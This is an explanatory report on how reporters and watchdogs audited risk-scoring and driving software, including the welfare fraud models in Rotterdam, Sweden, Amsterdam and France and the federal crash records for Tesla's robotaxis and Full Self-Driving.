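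Past arrests also go into the score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, notes that racial profiling influences a person's prior arrest record. Uneven policing could then raise a person's score and also make the score look accurate when it is checked against rearrests. Flores and colleagues accepted that differences in rearrest rates describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", but they did not regard these differences as bias in the test. The data can't separate the defendants' behavior from the system's.

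*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalyzes the Broward records to compare how soon Black and white defendants with the same risk score were arrested again. Any gap would point to influences beyond the score. The reporters' 2016 model had included a similar comparison. Among people with low scores, the rate of new arrests over time was about 32 percent higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. That could mean the score understated Black defendants' risk of offending, or that police watched them more closely. Rudin and colleagues agreed that convictions would be a somewhat better measure than arrests, but they did not have complete conviction records for the county.

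## Welfare fraud models: when the records include the model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has spent years examining the software that European welfare agencies use to pick benefit recipients for fraud checks. In Rotterdam, its reporters obtained a working model, so they could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. Rudin and her colleagues had to guess at the COMPAS formula from its scores. In Sweden, Lighthouse never saw the model but obtained records of whom it had wrongly flagged.

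### How Rotterdam released its model

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a model that reporters could run. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. It stopped after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data might bias the results, according to the WIRED story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished.

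Lighthouse Reports explains in its published method that the city's first reply included the code for building the model, the list of variables and some internal evaluations. Getting the model file took months of sometimes contentious negotiation. The city cited privacy in refusing to release the records of past investigations used to train the model, and sent a file of charts instead. When the reporters opened the code behind the charts, they found thousands of real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked Lighthouse to delete them. After consulting lawyers, Lighthouse decided to keep the records until publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

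The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consists of 500 decision trees, with each new tree built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Each tree sorts a person with up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and ends in a number. The program combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The effect of having children, for example, may depend on a person's age and gender, so nobody can work out what a single fact contributes by reading 500 trees, but anyone with the file can run the model.

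### One person, two scores

To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data. They made everyone in the first copy a man and everyone in the second a woman, kept all other details the same, and compared each person's two scores. They did the same for the other variables, and repeated the tests on a data set of invented people who resembled the real ones.

An auditor who has the model can score the same person twice, changing only the gender. The model's score depends only on its inputs, so gender must have caused any difference between the two scores. Résumé experiments test employers in the same way, by sending them applications that are identical except for one trait. A file of past decisions doesn't allow this comparison because it contains each person only once.

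Changing everyone's recorded gender from man to woman raised the average score by almost 0.02. The gap between women and men in the data was only 0.01, because women tended to have other characteristics that lowered their scores. In the synthetic data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, even though being a woman still raised a person's score. An auditor with only a list of the people flagged would have concluded that the model slightly disadvantaged men.

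The one-trait test showed a much smaller disparity for parents than the raw comparison did. The reporters counted anyone in the highest-scoring tenth as flagged, and parents were in that group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the figure was 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from traits associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Disparate impact can arise through such traits, so an audit that changes only one trait at a time may miss it.

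About 20 of the variables concerned language. People were 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth of scores when the reporters set their Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Age had the largest effect and could by itself move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size as the training data would have included about 880.

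The reporters also changed several traits at once and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Some combinations may not exist in real life, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and the reporters had to account for more than 130 dependencies between variables. Their cutoff also flagged a larger share of recipients than Rotterdam typically investigated, which was 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, or 3 to 5 percent, though Lighthouse reports that other cutoffs gave similar results.

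Rotterdam's most important omission was the outcomes of its past investigations. Without them, the reporters could not check whether young people broke the rules more often, which could have made their higher scores accurate. The outcomes might still have misled the reporters, because the city had chosen many of the people in the training data after anonymous tips or while investigating a particular group. About half the people in that data had broken a rule, sometimes by mistake, compared with 21 percent in a random sample.

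Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50 percent better than random selection. If that refers to the share of checks that find a violation, the model would raise it from 21 in 100 to about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another of the city's performance measures for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. The city accepted the overall findings of bias. It had changed the variables four times before giving up on the model, and it now considers the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

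### Sweden: outcomes without a model

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency refused almost everything that Lighthouse Reports and its partner, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, requested over three years. It would not say how many people its models had flagged. When the reporters, as an experiment, asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, it replied that they were confidential.

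In a 2018 report, the ISF, which supervises the agency, concluded that one of the agency's models did not treat people equally. The agency refused to release the data behind the report, but the reporters got it from the ISF, which had a copy. The data covered 6,129 investigations in 2017 of parents who had claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. For each case, the file recorded whether investigators had found a mistake in the application.

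Unlike Broward County's arrest records, the random cases show how often each group makes mistakes when suspicion plays no part in who gets checked. Lighthouse used them to estimate how many applicants in each group had made no mistakes, and then calculated how likely the model was to flag those applicants.

| Group | Compared with | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged | Flags more often correct for |
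|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 times as often | Over 1.7 times | Men |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background |
| No university degree | Degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | No degree |
| Below-median income | Above-median income | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | Below-median income |

In the last three rows, the two measures of fairness conflict, as they did for COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged more people in these groups, but its flags were also right more often. The disparity for women is the hardest to defend, because women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was wrong about them more often.

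All these ratios apply to a small risk, since the model picked only about one in 190 of the 977,730 applicants. The data were seven years old when the investigation appeared, and the agency refused to provide newer figures. Lighthouse received separate files for gender, income and the other traits and could not combine them, so it could not study overlapping groups such as foreign-born women. Without access to the model, it also could not tell which inputs produced the gaps.

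The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also had its own equal treatment procedure, which seems unnecessary if selection does no harm. When the reporters asked why the procedure existed, the agency said only that it was "appropriate".

That procedure was lenient. In its first step, a group fails only if its share of the people selected is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 percent of the random sample, so their share of those selected could fall to just above 22 percent. The agency could then investigate 3.5 times as many women as men without failing the test. The model passed when Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through the procedure.

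Sweden's data protection authority got involved in June 2025, and the welfare agency has since stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

### Amsterdam tries to correct its model

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for similar material in early 2023, the city complied at once. It was developing a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and it had tried hard to make the model fair. Lighthouse investigated with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published in 2025. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. This gave the reporters both a model and its outcomes, but they had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier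 results.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city's first version gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

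The city chose to equalize the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. For the other cases, it did the reverse. The model therefore learned a weaker link between suspicion and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants. When the city tested the new version on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

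Other gaps grew, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose the city had removed 4 wrong flags per 100 non-Dutch applicants and changed nothing else. The two groups would then be equal in the second row, at 13.7 percent. But the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the third row, would fall to 28 percent for non-Dutch applicants and stay at 39.6 percent for Dutch applicants, so that gap would grow from 6 points to 12.

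The correction also affected full-time parents, though it was not meant to. They were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting made this worse. A hypothetical model shows how this can happen. It uses two warning signs: a recent move, which is more common among migrants, and irregular income, which is more common among parents. If reweighting makes a recent move count for less, the model may rely more on irregular income to flag the same number of cases. Parents' scores then go up, even though nobody directly changed how the model treats them.

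From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse could not fully explain the reversal. One likely factor is that the city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which it had labeled as justified, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A correction that balanced the groups in the training data may therefore not have balanced them among real applicants.

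The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the end of the project to the remaining bias. The pilot also failed to meet the city's goals of fewer investigations and a higher share that found something. It mostly led to more investigations, with about the same success rate as before. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the model.

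### France publishes a model in use

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, scores more than 13 million households a month, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group and 14 other organizations challenged the system in 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026. The court told them that written arguments would close that month, and La Quadrature expected a hearing in the spring.

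Also in January 2026, Cnaf began using a new version and put its source code online for the first time. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency uses the model to find households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. The model is a logistic regression with one formula for periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations and another for periods after. Cnaf left out nationality, gender, place of residence and the results of earlier checks.

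Anyone can use the published coefficients to calculate by hand how a trait changes a household's estimated risk. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing, lists the odds ratios. In the first formula, receiving more than €250 a month of the benefit for low-paid workers has an odds ratio of 2.7. A household with an estimated risk of 5 percent without that benefit would have a risk of about 12 percent with it. Earning twice the minimum wage lowers the risk, with an odds ratio of 0.5.

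La Quadrature argues that this is direct discrimination on grounds of economic vulnerability, which French law prohibits. Cnaf replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. La Quadrature answers that needing a fact to calculate benefits does not justify using it to choose whom to investigate. A ruling for La Quadrature on this point could prohibit most targeting of investigations in means-tested benefits, since the inputs nearly always reflect income.

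The coefficients alone do not show how often single parents receive high scores. Nearly all single parents fall into the model's baseline category for employment, which adds nothing to their scores. Yet they made up 43 percent of the highest-scoring 5 percent of households under the old model, and between 40 and 43 percent under the new one's two formulas, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025). They accounted for 27 percent of the large, long-running overpayments that the model tries to find. La Quadrature's filing also cites an internal Cnaf study in which households with a non-EU member were over-represented among the highest scores, even though nationality is not an input. Cnaf told the court the study was not reliable.

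### Could people game a published model?

Agencies usually defend secrecy by saying that dishonest claimants could use a published model to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable for some inputs. Cnaf's second formula raises a claimant's score when they lower the income figure on a pre-filled declaration, depending on how often they do it and by how much. A claimant who reads the code could learn how much income to hide without attracting much attention.

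Most of the inputs are harder to manipulate. People cannot change their age, and Cnaf has its own records of the benefits it has paid. Someone could lie about a partner's job, but that is already a false declaration, which the agency might still catch through a random check or a tip. Publishing a model therefore helps a dishonest claimant mainly where a small lie lowers the score and the agency cannot otherwise verify the answer.

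The argument hardly applies to much of what Sweden withheld. A parent planning to cheat gains nothing from learning that the model wrongly flags women more often than men, and the agency declined to explain how such figures would help. It justified its secrecy by the scale of fraud, which it estimated at 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year for this one benefit. It had counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. When the reporters asked why it had chosen two days, the agency said that answering would make fraud easier. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of faulty applications counted as fraud, compared with just over 6 percent under a four-day rule.

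Rotterdam's release can't show whether publishing a fraud model helps people avoid checks, because the city had already retired the model. A public calculator based on it, *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, is therefore no use for that purpose. The French case is a better test because Cnaf was still presenting its model as in use, with its code public, in April 2026. Cnaf evidently considered the risk acceptable. But according to La Quadrature, five days after publishing the new code, Cnaf filed a brief that still defended keeping the old code secret.

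To find out whether publication helped people cheat, Cnaf would have to compare how often its checks found overpayments before and after January 2026. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because pre-filled declarations were also changing the kinds of mistakes people made over the same period.

### From a score to an investigation

A model's code does not show what caseworkers do with its scores. Cnaf's model prompted about 160,000 of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out in 2024, or 6.5 percent. Cnaf plays down the model's role by saying that it prompts less than 1 percent of checks, but that percentage is based on all 31.5 million checks, most of which are automatic comparisons of data.

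Cnaf's ethics committee looked at how staff had used the old model. They had not checked 37 percent of the files with scores of 0.9 or above within a year, which suggests that they used some judgment. But their software listed files in order of score, and they checked nearly all of the top 1 percent. How much staff rely on the score matters legally because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as such a decision when others relied heavily on it. The committee wanted Cnaf to study the new model's effects in practice because staff might not use it as they had used the old one.

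The harm to the people selected is harder still to measure. In Rotterdam, some investigations involved only a check of documents, while in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city scored about 30,000 people and selected around 1,000 a year. The city did not disclose how many lost benefits. These figures don't support the claim by Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, that the city had used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. For Sweden, Lighthouse describes parents left without money for basic necessities, but the ISF data do not record how often that happened.

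An auditor could measure the harm by comparing, over time, people who scored just above an agency's cutoff with people just below it, who should be similar except that fewer of them were investigated. That would require case files recording suspended payments, repayment demands and appeals. In April 2026 France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, criticized agencies for poorly evaluating how automated targeting affects the people selected. Its report, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), also found that the notices people received after a check often gave inadequate reasons, which makes a wrong decision harder to challenge.

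## Self-driving and driver-assistance crashes: public counts, private mileage

Reporters could request the welfare models under records laws because governments ran them. Carmakers run their own software, and those laws don't require them to answer reporters. But since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports every month. This gives outsiders a public record of harm involving privately run AI, though they often lack an account of each crash and the number of miles the cars drove.

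### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least under certain conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is the "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software that Tesla sells to car owners.

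The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads in which the self-driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
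| A tow truck took a vehicle away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the ADS car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The last row shows why a robotaxi that touches a curb at 2 miles per hour can end up in a federal crash database. A company must report a crash once it hears of one from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. Fines for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

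The amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, and loosened the reporting rules. A tow-away alone no longer triggers a Level 2 report, as it did under the original order. For ADS cars, NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold to filter out many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. It also dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. If a company's count fell after June 2025, the new rules alone could be the reason.

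The order runs for three years from its issue on April 24, 2025. The public files already include crashes from September 2026. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for the time being and asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Some commenters had asked that companies report their mileage, and others had asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined both requests. It described the order as an early warning of defects and said it had not designed the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies.

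### A newspaper's request and the meaning of "confidential"

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The request relies on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "confidential". The Supreme Court redefined that word in 2019, in a case that began with a reporter's request for data.

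The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in from food stamps. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Lower courts ordered it to release the amounts because nobody had shown that disclosure would cause the stores substantial competitive harm, the test courts had used since the 1970s. A grocery trade association took the case to the Supreme Court, which rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

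The new test made it easier for companies to keep records secret. Previously, a carmaker might have had to explain how a rival could profit from reading about a collision with a trailer. The test now depends mainly on whether the company usually keeps such information private, so Tesla can claim that its crash narratives are confidential even though Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its own.

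The ruling also gave agencies a way to keep records public, because the Court did not decide whether information can be confidential if the government never promised to protect it. In its order, NHTSA cites the case and tells companies that they have no assurance of privacy for anything on the form except the three fields. When a company properly claims that one of those fields is confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the agency's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

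### Seventeen crashes with the words restored

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. For most of a year it withheld the narrative of every robotaxi crash. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that it was the only ADS operator to do so. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress and that it would "suffer financial harm". In May 2026, it refiled its reports with all 17 narratives, covering crashes from July 2025 through March 2026.

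The redacted reports showed what a car hit and how fast it was going. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* described several crashes from those fields alone, and most of them looked different once the narratives became public.

| What the redacted report seemed to show | What the narrative adds |
|---|---|
| The car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight | Uneven pavement punctured a tire, which touched a curb as the car pulled over |
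| The car hit a city bus while both were stationary | A turning bus sideswiped the stopped car with its bicycle rack |
| The car hit an SUV at 2 mph while turning right | The SUV hit the car from behind as it waited to turn |
| The car collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph | The car's mirror hit a parked tow truck on a narrow street |

EVXL had cited the 17 mph crash, in contrast to the bus crash, as the kind that would reflect badly on the software. It had also warned, correctly, that nobody could tell such crashes apart without the narratives.

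Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, attributes eight of the 17 crashes to other road users. The robotaxi was stationary in six of those eight. In another seven crashes, the car made contact with something while the software was driving. These include the punctured tire and a dog that ran into the road. The other five were collisions with a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked truck, an electrical pole and a curb, all at 18 mph or less. The narratives therefore indicate that the software was not at fault in some crashes, but they make others look worse. They are still Tesla's own accounts, and they can't show whether other drivers are more likely to hit a car that hesitates at a junction.

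Remote operators were driving in the last two crashes. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because the car had stopped and would not continue. A remote operator took over and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Remote staff at other robotaxi companies typically advise the software and do not steer, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

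*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports five such crashes by September 2026. In two of the five crash reports, the remote operator appears only in the narrative, not in the field for the driver or operator. Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five. That may be correct under the 30-second rule, but anyone counting crashes without reading the narratives would have blamed the software for a human's driving in those two cases.

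### Matching redacted reports to the news

Tesla did not extend this openness to the cars it sells. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, as of October 15, 2026, Tesla still withheld the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports, along with the software version and the field about operating conditions. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives.

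Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but that share is weak evidence about how safe its cars are. Electrek believes Teslas drive more miles with driver assistance than any other make. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other carmakers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data connections may report more crashes for that reason alone.

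To recover what Tesla withheld, reporters turned to a second set of records, as Dedman had done with Atlanta's property sales. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal matched federal entries to state crash reports, and Electrek has been matching the federal entries to local news. The public file still gives the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed before the crash and time in Coordinated Universal Time. Electrek's reporters convert the time to local time and compare it with the time police gave. They then check that the city, vehicle and death match and that no other crash that month fits. They also file records requests with the police, partly to learn whether Tesla gave investigators its raw data or only its own interpretation.

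By mid-October, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes this way. In Moraine, Ohio, a vehicle killed a motorcyclist at an intersection, and every news outlet called it "a sedan". Tesla reported it as a Model X with driver assistance engaged. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 from behind after the car had stopped in a live highway lane, and state troopers could not explain why it had stopped. Tesla reported that driver assistance had been engaged and that the car was at 0 mph. A nearly identical crash happened in Mesa, Arizona, within weeks. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November, when the federal records were still redacted.

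A match shows that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but doesn't prove that it caused the crash. In Clute, Texas, a driver died after his car left the road at 104 mph, and police thought he might have had a medical emergency. He could have been pressing the accelerator or turned the system off seconds earlier. Electrek infers from a logged speed of 4 mph that a car in New Jersey was rolling through a stop sign under FSD, which is plausible, but confirming it would require the withheld fields. The two stationary cars are stronger evidence of a fault because the same unusual behavior appears twice. Matching can't produce a crash rate because it works only for crashes serious enough to make the news.

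One of the nine deaths, in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data when Electrek first noticed it in the news, but appeared in the next release. By September 2025, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports. That month, the agency listed more than 120 of them in a letter to the company, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla had reported some of the crashes several months or more after they happened.

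NHTSA asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash and whether system outages or faulty communication modules had delayed notification. It also asked what Tesla meant by "Internal Data Process Review", which the company had given as its source for some reports. The agency had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that never appeared in the federal data. Electrek described the inquiry as still open in October 2026. Until NHTSA resolves it, outsiders should treat counts for recent months as minimums.

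### Fourteen crashes in an unknown number of miles

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reported the crash count from federal data. Nobody outside Tesla knew how far the cars had driven. Electrek estimated 800,000 miles by extrapolating from Tesla's earnings figures, and EVXL divided that estimate by the 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles.

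Even with the right mileage, 14 crashes would be too few for a precise rate, because the same cars could drive the same distance again and have 10 crashes or 18. The usual calculation assumes that crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. It then looks for the averages that could plausibly have produced 14 crashes:

- If the true average were 7.7 crashes per 800,000 miles, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing 14 or more.
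- If the true average were 23.5, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing 14 or fewer.
- Dividing 800,000 miles by each average gives a 95 percent range of one crash per 105,000 miles to one per 34,000.

This range allows only for chance, not for error in the mileage figure. If the cars had driven 600,000 miles, the central estimate would be one crash per 43,000 miles, and if they had driven a million, it would be one per 71,000.

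EVXL compared the estimate with three figures for human drivers.

| Crashes counted for human drivers | Miles per crash | Expected in 800,000 miles | Robotaxi rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions of Tesla drivers, by Tesla's count | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4 times |
| Crashes that police recorded | 500,000 | 1.6 | 9 times |
| All crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | 4 | 3.5 times |

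These gaps are too large to be due to chance if the mileage is about right, because even one crash per 105,000 miles is worse than every human figure in the table. They might exist because the figures count different things. Tesla had to report a mirror that touched a parked truck and a tire that touched a curb in a parking lot. Few human drivers would tell the police about either.

If only three of the 14 crashes would have reached police records with a human driving, the rate would be one crash per 267,000 miles, about 1.9 times the police-recorded rate for humans. Allowing for chance, the rate could be between one per 91,000 miles and one per 1.3 million. The data would therefore fit a robotaxi that crashes five times as often as a human driver or less than half as often. The estimate that includes unreported crashes is meant to solve this problem, but nobody knows whether it includes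 contacts this slight.

Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused doesn't fix the comparison with human drivers unless the human figures leave them out too. Tesla's robotaxis drove on the streets of one city, while national figures include highway driving, where crashes are rarer. But the robotaxis also had safety monitors on board, who may have prevented some crashes. EVXL reported in its headline that the robotaxis crash four times as often as humans, as if all these differences canceled out.

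### Tesla releases some mileage

Tesla later announced some mileage totals, when it chose to. On an earnings call in July 2026, it cited more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later it announced 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On December 2 it announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. It gave no breakdown, so the total may include supervised rides or testing before the service opened, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

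"Notable" had no stated definition. Motorhead counts three crashes a month from May through July in cars without a monitor, then nine in August and six in September, and treats the increase as a sign that the cars are becoming less safe. But mileage was also growing, and Motorhead estimates that the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. If they had driven about 500,000 of those by the end of July, the nine crashes up to then amount to one per 56,000 miles, and the 15 in August and September to one per 100,000, so the rate per mile fell even though the monthly count rose. With so few crashes, the improvement could be chance, but these figures don't support the claim that the robotaxis became less safe.

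Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Here too, nobody can tell whether that is many or few without the Cybercab's own mileage.

In October Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service. A machine-written summary in *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site DoNews, gives the distance driven as 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) in seven cities up to October 18. Tesla claimed no injuries and no air bag deployments, compared with about nine injury crashes and four air bag deployments expected for human drivers.

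The federal file seems to contradict the claim about injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces an entry from September 2026 in which a robotaxi carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. One rider said they had sought medical care, and Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA as a minor injury with hospitalization. An allegation is enough to trigger a federal report, but Tesla may have counted only injuries that it or the police had confirmed. Adding this injury to Tesla's count would still leave it far below nine. The claim depends mainly on whether nine is the right number for the streets and hours in which the robotaxis drove.

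### Tesla's case for Full Self-Driving

Tesla makes bolder claims about the software it sells to owners. Its chief financial officer said a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed a chart with a claimed 85 percent reduction in crashes. For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with driver assistance on and one per 963,000 miles without it, according to EVXL.

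Reuters investigated these statistics in May 2026. On June 16 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in which Edward Markey and a fellow senator, Richard Blumenthal, drew on that investigation and listed four problems:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an air bag deployed, but compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The second group is larger and includes many milder crashes. National air bag data were available.
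- It compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are much older on average and lack many modern safety features.
- It blamed FSD for a crash only if the software was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30. A driver who grabs the wheel six seconds before impact, because the car is heading for trouble, would not count against FSD.
- It relied on data that the cars transmit automatically. A crash violent enough to destroy the transmitter may send nothing.

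All four would tend to make FSD look safer. As a hypothetical example of the first, if half of all tow-away crashes also set off an air bag, a fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would seem twice as safe. The letter shows that the published ratio can't establish that FSD is safer than a human driver. But because the sizes of the other three effects are unknown, it doesn't show that FSD is more dangerous.

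Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes the problem of older cars, but drivers choose when to turn the software on and take over when it struggles, so it covers a disproportionate share of the easy miles. Motorhead reports that 42 percent of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway, up from 36 percent a year earlier. A fair comparison would match each kind of road separately, though it would still measure the software and an alert human together.

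The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, fleet size, road types, and the method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of non-crash incidents, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. NHTSA had refused to add mileage three weeks earlier, partly because of the burden on companies, and noted that it could request mileage in any defect investigation. It evidently gathers such figures when it needs them. In October 2026 it opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles.

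Markey and Blumenthal also asked why NHTSA let Tesla redact its crash details at all, since the agency's chief counsel can reject a claim of confidentiality. NHTSA had said in May that it would keep reviewing the redactions to see whether it could release more. Five months later, Electrek found that Tesla's driver-assistance narratives were still almost entirely redacted.

### How far outsiders can check Waymo

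Although NHTSA does not require it, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, now more than 200 million miles in total, and a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers. Its researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. In September 2026 the company claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

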